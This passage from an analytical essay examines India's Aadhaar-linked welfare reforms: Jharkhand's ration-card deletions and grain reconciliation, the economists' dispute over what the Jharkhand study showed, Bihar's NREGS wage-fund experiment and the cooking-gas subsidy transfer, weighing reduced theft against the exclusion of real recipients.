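While the checks spread, Jharkhand also cancelled ration cards that it took to be fake. Between 2016 and 2018, the state cancelled 36 per cent of cards without a linked Aadhaar number and 2 per cent of cards with one, according to Muralidharan and colleagues. Yet about 88 per cent of a sample of the cancelled cards had belonged to real households.

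Such a purge risked excluding real families, because many had not linked their ration cards to Aadhaar and "ghosts" (beneficiaries who don't exist) were rare. An unlinked card was still more suspicious than a linked one, since ghosts can't enrol for Aadhaar.

Suppose that 30 of 1,000 cards are ghosts, the most consistent with the survey, and that all 30 are unseeded. Of the 970 cards held by real households, 23 per cent are also unseeded. The next step is to apply the state's deletion rates.

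| | Cards | Deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosts (all unseeded) | 30 | 11 |
| Real households, unseeded | 223 | 80 |
| Real households, seeded | 747 | 15 |
| Total | 1,000 | 106 |

Only about 12 per cent of the unseeded cards are ghosts (30 of 253). That is four times the rate in the whole list, so a missing number is some evidence of a ghost, but seven in eight unseeded cards still belong to real households. Of the 106 deleted cards, 95 are real, or 90 per cent, which is close to the surveyors' 88 per cent. The match is partly luck, because families went on seeding their cards after the survey that produced the 23 per cent, and the true number of deletions was probably lower than the table implies. Even if the purge had caught all 30 ghosts and deleted the same 95 real cards, three-quarters of the deleted cards would have been real.

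The 88 per cent may overstate the rate of wrongful deletion, because some of these real households may have been too well off to qualify or may have held a second card. But the state had justified the deletions by saying that the cards were fake, which was wrong in about seven cases out of eight.

The table also suggests that officials could make better use of the clue by visiting every unseeded household before deleting any. They would find roughly one ghost in every eight households. The visits would be a lot of work, but village officials can do them, and the other seven families would keep their food.

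### Santoshi Kumari

One of the families that lost their ration cards lived in Karimati, a village in Jharkhand's Simdega district. Their 11-year-old daughter, Santoshi Kumari, died on 28 September 2017. Her death became the best-known case in the argument over Aadhaar, and people on both sides have claimed more about it than they can show.

Nobody seriously disputes that the family had lost its food rations. According to Newslaundry's *Jharkhand minister admits Simdega girl's death 'a big failure of the government'* (2017), Saryu Rai, the state's food minister, accepted that the family had been refused rations and said the state had deleted its card on 22 July. Firstpost dated the cancellation to April. When the girl died, the family had been without a valid card for more than two months by the minister's date, or about five months by Firstpost's.

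It is nearly as clear that the card was deleted because it had no Aadhaar number. Activists who investigated the case told Scroll.in that the local block development officer had confirmed this. The activists were campaigning against the Aadhaar requirement and their report of the officer's statement is second-hand, but it fits the wider purge. The village's dealer served at least 700 households, and ten families had disappeared from the list for the same reason. Activists applied for a replacement card on the family's behalf, but it came two weeks after the death, according to HuffPost India (2017).

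The cause of death remains in dispute. Her mother, Koili Devi, said her daughter had died asking for rice. District officials attributed the death to malaria, and NDTV reported that the chief minister had ordered an inquiry into whether and why the family had been denied food, with findings due within 24 hours. The Wire carried the claim that she had not eaten for eight days, during a holiday when her school was closed and she could not get her free midday meal there. Both hunger and malaria may have contributed, because hunger makes it harder for a child to survive an infection. The public evidence doesn't establish which killed her, or whether she would have lived if the card had stayed valid.

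Her mother and sister petitioned the Supreme Court in 2018 with a local activist and a civil-liberties group. They asked for an independent investigation of starvation deaths, the restoration of all cancelled cards and compensation, according to the campaign group Right to Food and Nutrition. Their lawyer, Colin Gonsalves, told DW that people had starved in at least 10 to 15 states after such cancellations. This is an advocate's allegation, and no study has estimated the number of deaths. In 2021 the court called the cancellations a serious matter and asked the central government to respond.

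Gonsalves also made a narrower complaint, that officials cancelled cards without telling the holders first. The lack of notice matters whatever the cause of death, because if officials had sent a letter in June, the family could have contested the cancellation. By the time the dealer turned them away, the card had been cancelled, and they had to go without rations while they waited for a new one.

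### Ration checks in 2026

The system that Jharkhand adopted in a hurry is now almost universal in India. According to central government figures reported in Kashmir Life's *Centre Says 99.7 Per Cent PDS Ration Cards Aadhaar-Linked* (2026), 99.7 per cent of ration cards are linked to an Aadhaar number and 99.8 per cent of ration shops have a point-of-sale machine.

The first figure counts only the cards still on the list. If a state has 1,000 cards and deletes all 230 that are unlinked, its linking rate rises from 77 to 100 per cent without any more cards being linked. The second figure counts machines and doesn't measure how often the fingerprint check fails. To find out how many people leave without grain, the government would have to record failed attempts and follow up the families who stopped coming.

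States are now requiring all cardholders to verify their identity again, through a process called e-KYC (electronic "know your customer"), or risk losing benefits. In Telangana, which was part of Andhra Pradesh during the Smartcard experiment, this covers 10.5 million cards and 34 million people, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Ration Card e-KYC Mandatory by July 31; No Deadline Extension Yet* (2026). The state extended the deadline by a month four days after that article appeared.

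Karnataka also postponed its deadline for ration card identity checks (e-KYC), from 30 September to 20 October, after crowds at the shops and server failures, Hruthin (2026) reported in the newspaper Kannada Prabha. The food department then warned that a check done at home on the central government's phone app would not count in Karnataka. By November it was giving final notice of a deadline on the 10th. People who missed it could lose their food rations and other state benefits, including a cash payment to women who head households. Kerala also asked for more time, according to Hindustan Times' *Keralam seeks extension of deadline for ration card e-KYC* (2026).

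The extensions are a good sign, since Jharkhand's trouble came partly from haste. They also show how hard it is to scan tens of millions of people by a fixed date. Those who miss the last deadline will probably include ghost beneficiaries, migrants working in another state, and bedridden people, and officials won't be able to tell which is which from the missed deadline alone.

Checks of the rolls do find people who shouldn't be on them. In September, Hindustan Times' *PDS checks* (2026) reported that the central government had flagged 262,000 of its own employees as possibly drawing subsidised grain wrongly. Checks at the shop would not catch them, because their fingerprints would match. ANI's *Panel Recommends Expanding Food Security Coverage, SMART-PDS* (2026) reported that a parliamentary committee had counted nearly 7.9 million unfilled places under the food law. The committee urged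 the government to add eligible households promptly and to improve verification.

Officials have also added other ways to pass the check. Jammu and Kashmir has introduced face recognition, and after confusion among cardholders its food secretary clarified that nobody has to use it to collect a ration. One district has put iris scanners in all 471 of its ration shops, mainly for elderly people and labourers whose fingerprints don't scan. But according to the newspaper Punjabi Jagran (2026), people who have had a lens implanted since they enrolled must update their Aadhaar record first. Old people are the most likely to have worn fingerprints and to have had cataract surgery, so for some of them both checks may fail.

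The poorest families may soon lose more grain when a member fails an identity check. They currently get 35 kilos a month regardless of how many names are on their ration card, so a family of four that loses a name still gets 35. A draft amendment to the food law would give them 7 kilos per person, up to the same 35, as Shagun reported in *India's poorest ration-card holders may see cereal quota tied to family size*. The family of four would then get 28 kilos, or 21 if one member failed the check and the state removed their name.

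## Jharkhand: cutting grain deliveries to match the fingerprint records

In July 2017 Jharkhand began using the sales records from its ration-shop machines to set grain deliveries. It subtracted the grain that each dealer should still have had in stock from the full monthly delivery, a policy called *reconciliation*. The fingerprint checks had not reduced theft on their own, and Karthik Muralidharan later said that their main point had been to make reconciliation possible.

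Theft fell for a while, but more than a million people went without food rations, and the state suspended the policy after four months. In the autumn of 2020, two teams of economists who had agreed about the fingerprint checks argued over what the episode had proved.

### Grain that existed only in the records

Suppose the families on a shop's list are entitled to 100 sacks a month in total, and the dealer records handing out 85. Under the old rule, the next delivery is still 100 sacks, so the dealer can sell the spare 15 to a trader every month. Under reconciliation, the next delivery is 85 sacks, which together with the 15 in the storeroom is enough to give every family its full entitlement. A dealer who has already sold the 15 keeps the money from that sale but has no spare sacks to sell the next month.

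The trouble arose because Jharkhand counted all the grain recorded as unsold since each shop got its machine. Muralidharan and colleagues give the example of a dealer who hands out 85 per cent of each month's supply. After eight months, the records show 8 × 15 = 120 per cent of a month's grain in stock. The next delivery is therefore zero, and the dealer has to supply the village from a storeroom that may have been empty for months.

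Actual balances were nearly as large. By the end of June the average dealer in the subdistricts that had adopted the machines early had a recorded balance of more than 7.7 tonnes, according to Jean Drèze, Reetika Khera and Anmol Somanchi in Ideas for India. That is about a month's supply for a typical shop with 300 cards. Dealers had sold some of it illegally. Other grain had stayed in the shop because customers had left for seasonal work or the scanner had rejected them, and some may have spoilt.

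The next table shows how many sacks the state would send each month if the dealer in the example had sold the whole surplus and the state applied the rule strictly.

| | July | August | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| State forgives the past stock | 100 | 85 | 85 |
| State counts the past stock, and customers scan for full rations even when the shop is short | 0 | 65 | 85 |
| State counts the past stock, and customers scan only for grain they receive | 0 | 0 | 0 |

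In the bottom row the shop never recovers, because only a recorded sale can reduce the recorded stock and the dealer has nothing to sell. In the middle row deliveries are back to normal by September, but by then the villagers have given fingerprints for 170 sacks and received only 65. The state has recovered 105 of the 120 missing sacks, all from villagers who hadn't taken any.

### Measuring a change that began everywhere at once

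The state started reconciliation everywhere in the same month, 11 months after the early subdistricts got their machines and two months after the late ones did. That left no area without it to serve as a comparison, so Muralidharan and colleagues treated the start date as a natural experiment. They projected the earlier trends in deliveries and in households' reported rations past July and measured how far the real figures differed from those projections.

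Anything else that changed in July 2017 would look like an effect of reconciliation. The researchers checked for this in two ways. First, they looked at sugar, salt and kerosene, which ration shops also sold but the state did not reconcile. If a transport strike or a bad monsoon had disrupted the shops, supplies of these goods should have dropped too, but they did not.

The other check used the original lottery, which decided which shops got their machines first. Those shops had nearly a year of unsold grain on the books, while the later ones had only two months of it. If reconciliation caused the drop, the drop should have been larger at the shops with more recorded stock, and it was. This part of the evidence is experimental, even though the start of reconciliation was not.

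In their reply to the critics in Ideas for India, Muralidharan's team described the statistical method as pre-specified, meaning they had committed to it in advance, a practice meant to stop researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking answer. Drèze, Khera and Somanchi had already noted that the team's original plan did not mention reconciliation, and that the plan which did was dated April 2018, well after the surveyors had finished. The commitment is therefore weaker than it sounds, though the details of the method matter little when a drop is as abrupt as the one in July.

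### Who paid in the first month

Muralidharan and colleagues compared the fall in what the state sent with the fall in what households received. Dealers made up the difference by either stealing less or handing out old stock. The last two rows of the table follow from the two above them.

| July 2017 | Late subdistricts | Early subdistricts |
|---|---|---|
| Past records counted against the dealer | 2 months | 11 months |
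| Fall in what the state sent | 19 per cent | 37 per cent |
| Share of that fall borne by recipients | 22 per cent | 34 per cent |
| Recipients' loss, as a share of a normal delivery | about 4 per cent | about 13 per cent |
| Dealers' loss, as a share of a normal delivery | about 15 per cent | about 24 per cent |

Dealers bore most of the cut. Household surveys earlier in the year had put leakage at about 20 per cent. If it was still that high in June, dealers in the early subdistricts lost slightly more in July than they normally stole in a month, so some must have been handing out old stock or buying grain to make up the shortage.

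Recipients bore a larger share of the cut where it was deeper. A dealer who is 19 per cent short can perhaps cover most of the gap by giving up that month's theft, but one who is 37 per cent short probably can't. The families on the list have no other shop to use, so they can't threaten to leave.

Dealers did not keep absorbing their share of the cut. Over the whole four months, recipients bore 49 per cent of it. Drèze, Khera and Somanchi worked out from the study's tables that by the fourth month leakage was above its earlier trend, while recipients were still getting less than before.

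Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that reconciliation left 1.2 to 1.7 million people without rations. Adding the nearly 300,000 who lost access because of the fingerprint checks gives the total in their published abstract, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients cut off at some point during the reforms. Their 2020 estimate was over two million. The study area had about 15 million recipients, so the published range means that one in ten or slightly more lost their rations for at least a month. Many of them were collecting again by the autumn, but losing a month's rice is a serious hardship for a family with no savings.

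Two members of Drèze's team, who were in rural Jharkhand at the time, visited villages in Latehar district where everyone had missed a month's rations and nobody knew why. Some dealers correctly told people that no grain had come.

Dealers and cardholders complained, and the state granted many exemptions. In the second to fourth months, the records showed many dealers with negative stocks, which is impossible. Muralidharan's team took this as a sign that the state was no longer enforcing its rule. The policy had largely ended in practice by the time the state formally suspended reconciliation.

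### Why people signed for grain they never got

Reconciliation gave dealers a new argument for getting a customer's fingerprint without handing over the full ration. A dealer could tell a customer that unless she scanned, the village would get less grain the next month, or none. The reply in Ideas for India acknowledged that this was true. The villagers in the middle row of the first table are behaving sensibly, because scanning in July without receiving grain is the only way to get any in August.

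The new rule could also help customers. Under the old system a dealer lost nothing by sending a family away, but under the new rule any grain sold without a fingerprint stayed on the dealer's account. A dealer who needed the scan would be less likely to turn a customer away empty-handed, and a confident customer might insist on the whole ration. Muralidharan's team raised both possibilities, but their data don't directly show which was more common.

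Some dealers didn't bargain. In Ideas for India, the critics described dealers who scanned fingers on one day and distributed grain on another, or told customers that a scan had failed when it had worked. Others spread the shortage by taking an extra 5 kilos from a family's ration for several months. Muralidharan's own survey data suggest that after July some machines recorded sales to people who had received nothing.

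Reconciliation also made it more expensive for dealers to help people who couldn't authenticate. The critics give the example of a widow living alone whose fingerprints won't scan. Few cardholders could use the official fallback, a one-time password sent by phone, but before July a friendly dealer could give her rice anyway, because the next delivery would replace it. Under reconciliation, the machine has no record of her rice leaving the shop, so the state assumes the dealer still has it and deducts it from the next delivery. At the market price in the earlier example, her 5 kilos would cost the dealer about Rs 100, far more than she pays for them.

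If the dealer stops helping her, her rice stays in the shop and the state sends 5 kilos less the next month. In the government's accounts, this looks the same as removing a ghost. It would happen every month, even with no past stock involved, so the state would be saving money on the people whom the scanner rejects.

### The clean-slate estimate

Muralidharan and colleagues offered two explanations for the recipients' losses. The losses might have come from the opening balance, because the state charged dealers at once for up to 11 months of missing grain, which would happen only once. Or they might have come from the dealers' new power over their customers, which would last as long as reconciliation did.

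To tell these apart, they estimated the effect of a *clean slate*, in which every dealer starts with a recorded stock of zero. The state never tried this, so they extrapolated from the lottery, which had given some shops much larger opening balances than others.

The first-month figures allow a crude estimate of this. The early subdistricts had nine more months of records than the late ones, and recipients there lost about 8 points more of a normal delivery, or a little under one point for each extra month. Subtracting two months' worth from the late subdistricts' loss of 4 points leaves about 2. The same calculation for dealers leaves a loss of about 13 points, so it removes most of the harm to recipients while keeping most of the fall in theft.

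Muralidharan's team did this properly, using dealers' recorded balances, and got a somewhat better result for recipients. Leakage would still have fallen significantly, though by less than it did, and recipients would on average have received no less than before. The team concluded that the harm came mainly from how the state introduced reconciliation.

Drèze, Khera and Somanchi called this very speculative, an opaque extrapolation that used noisy data and an "instrumental variable of doubtful validity". An *instrumental variable* shifts the cause being studied and affects the outcome only through that cause. Here the instrument is the lottery, which shifted the opening balances. Muralidharan's team found the criticism puzzling, since random assignment is the standard source of a good instrument, and said that nobody had suggested any other way the lottery could have affected rations after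 July.

The lottery is a reasonable but imperfect instrument for opening balances. It made the early and late subdistricts alike on average at the start, but opening balances may not have been the only difference between them by July 2017. Dealers in the early subdistricts had nine more months to learn how to cheat with the machines. If practice made them better at getting customers to sign for missing grain, then some of the harm attributed to old stock came from that skill, and clearing the old balances would help less than the estimate suggests. But families there also had longer to link their cards, which might bias the estimate the other way.

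The extrapolation is smaller than the critics suggest. The late subdistricts had only two months of records and were already close to a clean slate. Their recipients lost about 4 per cent of a normal delivery in the first month. A smaller balance is unlikely to have hurt them more, so recipients would probably have lost between nothing and 4 per cent at the start of a clean-slate reform, far less than the 13 per cent in the early subdistricts.

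The estimate can't show how dealers would behave after a year or two, because it covers only four months, when the state was enforcing the rule less and less and dealers new to reconciliation had barely begun to adapt. It is also an average, so recipients as a group could get as much grain as before while a widow with worn fingerprints got none.

### The argument over what the study showed

The quarrel began with how Muralidharan's team had presented the results to the public. In February 2020 they wrote in Hindustan Times that leakage had fallen, without mentioning that the state had abandoned reconciliation within four months. Muralidharan also tweeted that requiring Aadhaar had considerably reduced leakage, and attached the paper's title page, with its subtitle "Experimental Evidence from India". The experiment had found no such reduction. The Wire also doubted whether anyone could fairly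 call such a brief policy a success.

The critics replied in Ideas for India in September 2020, partly by writing an alternative abstract for the same study. It described the fingerprint checks, the cancelled cards and reconciliation as "three successive disasters". They said it was as faithful to the findings as the real one. The study's numbers can support either abstract, although the critics' version left out the fall in theft in the summer of 2017.

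Muralidharan's team replied in Ideas for India three weeks later. They conceded that they should have told readers that the result on the fingerprint checks came from an experiment and the result on reconciliation from a natural experiment. They said they had not drawn the distinction because they were equally confident in both results. They denied intending to mislead, and said that they had always reported the harm to recipients and that other readers had accused them of exaggerating it.

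The two sides also argued about which figures to quote. The February 2020 draft of the paper had stated that most of the cut fell on dealers, which was true only of the first month. The researchers corrected this in April, but their article in Ideas for India that month still used the earlier figures. In their reply, they defended the first-month split (66 per cent borne by dealers, 34 per cent by recipients) as a better guide to the long run, because the state was still following its own rules in July, the first month.

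This defence fits badly with their clean-slate argument. In July the state charged dealers for the old stock, which the researchers say would not happen again, so the first-month figures describe a one-off shock. The four-month figures are the right ones for what happened to people in Jharkhand, but they describe a policy that was breaking down. Neither set is much of a guide to how an established system would divide the losses.

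Drèze, Khera and Somanchi said that the fall in July was a temporary recovery of past leakage and should not count as a lasting reduction. Muralidharan's team answered that nobody had offered any other reason for the sudden drop. They pointed to the placebo goods, the larger drop in the early subdistricts and the lower bribes that dealers expected to pay for licences. They added that the critics accepted the finding on exclusion, which came from the same method.

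These arguments are good, but they establish only that reconciliation caused the drop. In their final reply, in Ideas for India that November, the critics said that the lack of an experiment had never been their main objection. They wanted convincing evidence of any kind that leakage had stayed down, and there was none. Muralidharan's team had already accepted that a policy that collapsed so quickly could provide only limited evidence about a sustained one.

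The evidence shows that reconciliation reduced theft in July 2017, that it cut off a very large number of people who were entitled to food, and that the reduction in theft faded within about three months. It doesn't show whether a gentler version would have kept theft down. The data favour a clean slate over what Jharkhand did, but no state in the study tried one.

The critics continued to cite the case as a warning. *On the perils of embedded experiments*, published by Developing Economics in 2022, used it as an example of how researchers can embellish a trial's findings as evidence is turned into policy.

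### Whether less theft has to mean more exclusion

Drèze, Khera and Somanchi also objected to the general lesson that Muralidharan's team drew from Jharkhand about the trade-off between corruption and exclusion. The earlier fall in grain losses supported their objection. National surveys between 2001–02 and 2007–08 implied that 80 to 85 per cent of Jharkhand's subsidised grain went missing. By early 2017, the figure was about 20 per cent in the subdistricts that still kept paper ledgers.

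The critics credit that improvement to wider coverage, computerised records, public audits and, above all, cardholders who knew what they were entitled to. These changes reduced both theft and exclusion, and fingerprints played no part in them. In neighbouring Chhattisgarh, the critics write, dealers had almost stopped giving short rations, also without Aadhaar. This shows that the trade-off between theft and exclusion came from the particular reforms Jharkhand chose in 2016 and 2017. It doesn't prove that the earlier methods would have removed the last 20 per cent, which may be harder to reach.

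Muralidharan's team did not really disagree. They wrote that their figures did not represent a fixed trade-off between reducing theft and excluding recipients, and again blamed the state's focus on savings for the harm. Both sides also agreed that reconciliation needs complete records of what dealers hand out, which an offline smartcard can supply without a live check against the Aadhaar database. The critics preferred smartcards for that reason. Muralidharan's team doubted that the technology was the main problem, since recipients had fared no worse where the machines had to work online.

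They disagreed about what to do next. Muralidharan's team saw Aadhaar as a way to let people collect rations from any shop or choose cash instead of grain. The critics expected either change to cause the same chaos on a larger scale, and complained that the reply offered no clear remedy for exclusion. They also suggested that the answer depends on who one is advising. A government adviser can recommend a new use of Aadhaar on condition that officials treat recipients better, but someone advising the recipients has to ask whether officials will do so.

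Muralidharan and colleagues were more specific in their 2022 review, which recommends offline fallbacks for people who can't pass the check. Under reconciliation, the state would also have to credit the dealer for grain handed out without a scan, or the dealer would pay for every customer who used the fallback. Officials would then have to trust the dealer's word for those sales, as they did with the paper ledgers.

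Jharkhand brought reconciliation back in August 2018, after the researchers had finished their surveys. In 2020 neither team could say whether it had worked better the second time.

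## Bihar's wage funds and India's cooking-gas subsidy: savings in the government's accounts

Two earlier Indian reforms changed how public money moved, mostly without changing how people collected their benefits. In 2012 Bihar, Jharkhand's neighbour, changed how village councils drew money for NREGS wages. A year later the central government began paying its cooking-gas subsidy into bank accounts. Within months, the first reform had cut recorded spending and the second had cut subsidised sales. It is less clear how much of the drop in spending had been theft.

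### How village councils drew their wage money

Bihar is one of India's poorest states, and in 2009–10 about 77 per cent of households there that wanted NREGS work couldn't get it. *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2020) reports this figure and a randomised test of the new system for wage funds. Santhosh Mathew, one of the paper's five authors, was the senior official in the state's rural development department and helped to design the reform.

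Under the old system, a village council got an advance at the start of the year. When that ran out, the council asked the subdistrict office for more, certifying that it had spent the previous funds. The certificate didn't list who had worked. Subdistrict officials approved the request and passed it to the district, which authorised a transfer from the state's account. This took three months on average, and the officials along the way could demand a share. Village heads estimated that 21 to 30 per cent of the programme's spending went on such payments.

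The council typed the workers' names into a public database only afterwards. Six months after the money went out, the average council had accounted for about 60 per cent of it. By the time an auditor asked a labourer whether she had worked six days in June, the labourer might have left the village or forgotten.

The new system gave councils no advance for wages. After a spell of work, a council official entered the workers' names and the sums due on the state's payment platform, which released the money without needing approval from the subdistrict or district. Few councils had the equipment, so officials usually travelled to the subdistrict office, where an operator helped them upload the names. As before, the council then sent the bank or post office a cheque and a list, and workers collected their wages there.

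The reform was not certain to reduce theft. Auditors now had names to check while memories were fresh, which made inventing workers riskier. But the reform also cut out the higher officials who had been taking a share of whatever the village official stole, so a village official who went on stealing could keep more.

### Seven months in Bihar

A lottery in June 2012 assigned the new system to 69 of 195 subdistricts, in an area with 33 million people. The system ran from September 2012 to March 2013, but the central government froze Bihar's funds until mid-December because the state had poorly documented its spending. When the money came, council officials went on strike for two weeks. Fewer than a fifth of the councils assigned to the new system had used it by December, and about 60 per cent had by April. The figures below are intent-to-treat estimates, so they include the councils that never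 logged in.

| | Difference in the reform subdistricts |
|---|---|
| Spending from village council accounts | −24 per cent |
| Days of work in the official database | −13 per cent |
| Households that told surveyors they had worked | +0.9 points, from about 3 per cent |
| Wages that households reported | somewhere between −33 and +69 per cent |
| Wait for wages, September to December | +46 days, on top of 70 |
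| Median cash, savings and other movable wealth that officials declared | −10 per cent |

The state drew about $6 million less for these councils than it otherwise would have. If real jobs had disappeared along with the money, households should have reported less work, but Banerjee and colleagues surveyed 9,670 households and found no drop. The range of their estimate for the change in the share of households working goes from zero to a large rise, which rules out a fall like the 10 per cent drop in the number of workers on the official books. Surveyors also looked for 4,165 ponds, roads and other projects on the register and found 85 per cent of them, with no difference between the groups.

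The wage figures are much weaker. So few households had worked that the survey can't rule out that workers lost a third of their pay, which is more than the whole fall in spending. Households also had to remember work from up to ten months earlier. The researchers tested the gap between official spending and reported wages directly and found that it had narrowed. Theft therefore very probably fell, but the survey is too imprecise to show by how much.

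### The names that disappeared

To look for ghost workers, the researchers compared more than six million names in the job scheme's database with 34 million names in a census of the same villages. Someone on the payroll but not in the census may be a ghost worker, or their name may be spelled differently in the two sources. Spelling differences should be about as common in both groups of subdistricts, so a difference between the groups in the share of unmatched names would still suggest a difference in ghost workers.

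Among jobcards with one worker, 68 per cent matched the census in the comparison subdistricts and about 70 per cent in the reform ones. This difference is small next to the 24 per cent fall in spending, but it understates the effect because the number of people on the books also fell by about 10 per cent. If that drop applied equally to these cards, the reform cut every 100 cards showing work to about 90, and the number without a census match from 32 to 27. Only about half of the names that disappeared were therefore missing from the census. The others matched somebody, and as households reported no loss of work, many of them were probably quasi-ghosts.

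Officials' declared wealth is the most striking evidence but the least secure. Bihar required the scheme's officials to declare their assets, and those in the reform subdistricts declared less. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that village and subdistrict officials lost Rs 308 million and district officials Rs 255 million, together 83 per cent of the fall in spending. This fits poorly with their estimate that the state saved about Rs 341 million, which is much less than the officials' combined losses. The figure for district officials also doesn't come from the lottery. Every district in the study contained subdistricts with and without the reform, so the researchers compared those districts with the rest of Bihar. The declarations support the claim that officials took less, but the sums are too rough to use as a measure of theft.

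### Who gained

When officials stole less in Andhra Pradesh, the money went to workers, while in Bihar it stayed with the government. This is probably because Andhra Pradesh's cards kept officials from withdrawing villagers' wages, and Bihar did not change how wages were withdrawn. A Bihar official who feared an audit could leave some villagers' names off the reports without having to offer them any work.

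The new system also lengthened the wait for wages in Bihar, which was already more than two months. The bank had been getting one large request from each council and now got many small ones, so it held them until it had a large batch. Council officials also put off the trip to the subdistrict office. Late paperwork, which used to delay the auditors, now delayed the wages.

So local officials had good reason to fight the reform, and villagers had no reason to defend it. The officials could also point to the only results visible at the time, lower spending and later wage payments, which made the programme look as if it was failing. Bihar dropped the system in April 2013, before the household survey was finished. Andhra Pradesh nearly scrapped its cards the same year, but there the researchers had survey results to show the state's leaders.

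The central government, which paid for most of the scheme and received the savings, continued the reform. Between 2012 and 2015 it moved nearly all districts to a similar system that sent wages straight to workers' accounts. The rural development ministry cited the Bihar study when it asked the cabinet to approve the change. Banerjee and colleagues compared districts as they joined the new system and found that spending on wages fell by 19 per cent and stayed lower for several years. The estimated fall is 14 per cent after allowing for each district's own trend.

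This is good evidence that officials didn't soon find a way round the system. But there was no household survey this time, so Banerjee and colleagues can only suggest, from the Bihar results, that spending fell because less was stolen. Spending also falls when labourers give up on a scheme that pays four months late. The national version didn't require officials to enter the names twice, so delays may have been shorter than in Bihar.

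### Two prices for the same gas

In India, three state-owned oil companies supply cooking gas in steel cylinders to local distributors, whose deliverymen take them to customers' doors. Until 2013, households bought gas at a fixed subsidised price, while restaurants paid the full price plus tax for the same gas.

If a household pays Rs 400 for a cylinder and a tea stall pays Rs 1,100 for the same amount of gas, a deliveryman can order a cylinder in the name of a household that doesn't exist and sell it to the stall for Rs 800. He makes Rs 400 and the stall saves Rs 300. The distributors were well organised and resisted limits on such sales. When the rules treated the sale of more than 50 unaccounted-for household cylinders as a serious irregularity, dealers wanted the limit raised to 300.

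Under the Direct Benefit Transfer scheme, everyone paid the market price for a cylinder, say Rs 900, and the government sent the Rs 500 subsidy to the customer's bank account. To get it, a household had to give its bank details and verify its Aadhaar number once. The deliveryman's fake household had no Aadhaar number, so he had to pay Rs 900 for a cylinder he could sell for perhaps Rs 1,000, which was hardly worth the risk. The scheme therefore reduced the profit from diversion, which checking identities at the door wouldn't have done by itself.

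The government started the scheme in 20 districts in June 2013 and let people join voluntarily for about three months before making it compulsory. By January 2014 the scheme had reached 291 districts but was compulsory in only 40. In March, just before a general election and after a lot of lobbying, the government scrapped it. The new government brought it back that November and extended it to the whole country within months.

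### What happened to sales

Barnwal (2024), in *Curbing Leakage in Public Programs*, used this stop and start as a natural experiment, applying a method called *difference-in-differences* to compare the change in sales in districts that adopted the scheme with the change over the same months in districts that hadn't. The early districts weren't a random sample, because the government had chosen them for having many people who already had Aadhaar numbers. But both groups of districts had been buying gas at similar rates before the reform.

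In the second wave of districts, where the scheme was compulsory for about ten weeks, sales of household cylinders fell by 27 per cent, while the same distributors' sales of commercial cylinders rose by 14 per cent. When the government ended the scheme, household sales rose by 25 per cent and commercial sales fell by 11 per cent. (Barnwal reports these changes as logarithms, converted here to percentages.) Barnwal's earlier summary, *Curbing leakage in public programmes*, put the fall in household purchases at 11 to 14 per cent. This lower range is probably safer to rely on, because households can keep a spare cylinder, and some may have stocked up before the deadline and bought less during the ten weeks.

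Barnwal also studied the black market. Surveyors stopped deliverymen in the street, said they had no gas connection and asked to buy a cylinder "in black". While the scheme was running, 18 per cent of the deliverymen refused to discuss a sale, compared with 4 per cent after it ended. Surveyors also asked small businesses, mostly samosa and tea sellers, what they had been paying. The black-market price fell by up to 19 per cent after the scheme ended, as one would expect if household gas was flowing back to illegal buyers.

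### What the sales figures can't separate

The reversal in March 2014 makes it hard to blame the drop on anything except the scheme, but it doesn't show who had stopped buying. A deliveryman with 30 fake accounts and a real family that had never managed to link its bank account would both have stopped buying, then started again when the subsidized price came back.

The commercial sales and the black-market prices are better evidence of theft, since a family losing its subsidy doesn't cause a restaurant to buy more gas. They show that the scheme stopped some diversion, but not that diversion accounts for the entire fall in household sales.

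Records for individual accounts give limited evidence on which ones were fake. Accounts that had been buying unusually many cylinders were the least likely to enrol, as one would expect of fakes. Households that did enrol bought about as much gas as before. But about a fifth of the households in the first districts enrolled late, and their purchases dropped in the first month that enrolment was compulsory and recovered over the next few. These households were real by Barnwal's own test, which assumes that only real households can enrol. So some of the accounts that hadn't enrolled when the scheme ended could also have belonged to real households that needed more time.

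Barnwal's study can't rule out that part of the saving came from exclusion. Checking would have meant visiting the addresses of accounts that stopped buying. Barnwal did use a national survey of household spending, but it overlapped with only two full months of the compulsory scheme, and the families in it can't be matched to particular gas accounts. The rest of the saving didn't all come from stopping theft either, because some better-off families didn't bother to claim the subsidy. When the government later invited people to give it up, more than 10 million households did so within a year.

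The Center for Global Development's 2017 policy paper *Fuel Subsidy Reform in Developing Countries* judged that the reform had succeeded in reducing diversion and improving service. That seems fair for the people who had gas in 2013. They were mostly urban and fairly well off, since at the 2011 census only 11 per cent of rural households cooked mainly with gas.

It's more doubtful for the poor families who joined later through Ujjwala, which has provided gas connections since 2016. *Timing the Transfer* (Afridi, Barnwal and Sarkar, 2024) studied what happened when the market price and the bank transfer rose by the same amount. The net price of gas didn't change, but Ujjwala households bought fewer cylinders, according to ICPP's *Reforming LPG Subsidy Program for India's Energy Transition* (2024), a policy brief based on data from a district in Madhya Pradesh. They had to pay the full price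 upfront, and many couldn't. These families had passed every identity check but still lost part of their subsidy, because the government pays it only on cylinders that people buy.

The transfer could also go astray after the government had paid it. The computer scientist Subhashis Banerjee describes one such case in *Aadhaar's Success Story Deserves a Closer Look* (2026). Until the authorities intervened in December 2017, shop agents for the phone company Airtel used the fingerprint check for new SIM cards to open bank accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The subsidy is paid into whichever account is currently linked to the Aadhaar number, so about Rs 1.9 billion of gas money went into more than three million of these accounts, and the government's books recorded all of it as having reached the right person.

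### The official savings figures

The Indian government credits Aadhaar-linked payments with savings totalling hundreds of billions of rupees. Such claims usually start from a count of names removed from a list. The food-subsidy claim of $2.1 billion, for example, comes to about $91 for each deleted name.

The reported saving from ending gas subsidies can also rise with the price of gas. Suppose the scheme ends the subsidy on a million accounts that each bought five cylinders a year, and the subsidy is Rs 200 a cylinder. The government can report a saving of Rs 1 billion a year. If the world price of gas then rises and takes the subsidy to Rs 400, the reported saving doubles, even though the scheme hasn't stopped any more fraud.

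One widely cited savings total contains a cruder error, confusing the money sent through the transfer system with the fraud the system prevented. The economist Reetika Khera, who co-wrote the Jharkhand survey, found this by tracing the total to its source, as Subhashis Banerjee recounts. If the government pays out Rs 100 through the new system and the old one would have lost Rs 5 of it, the saving is Rs 5, not Rs 100.

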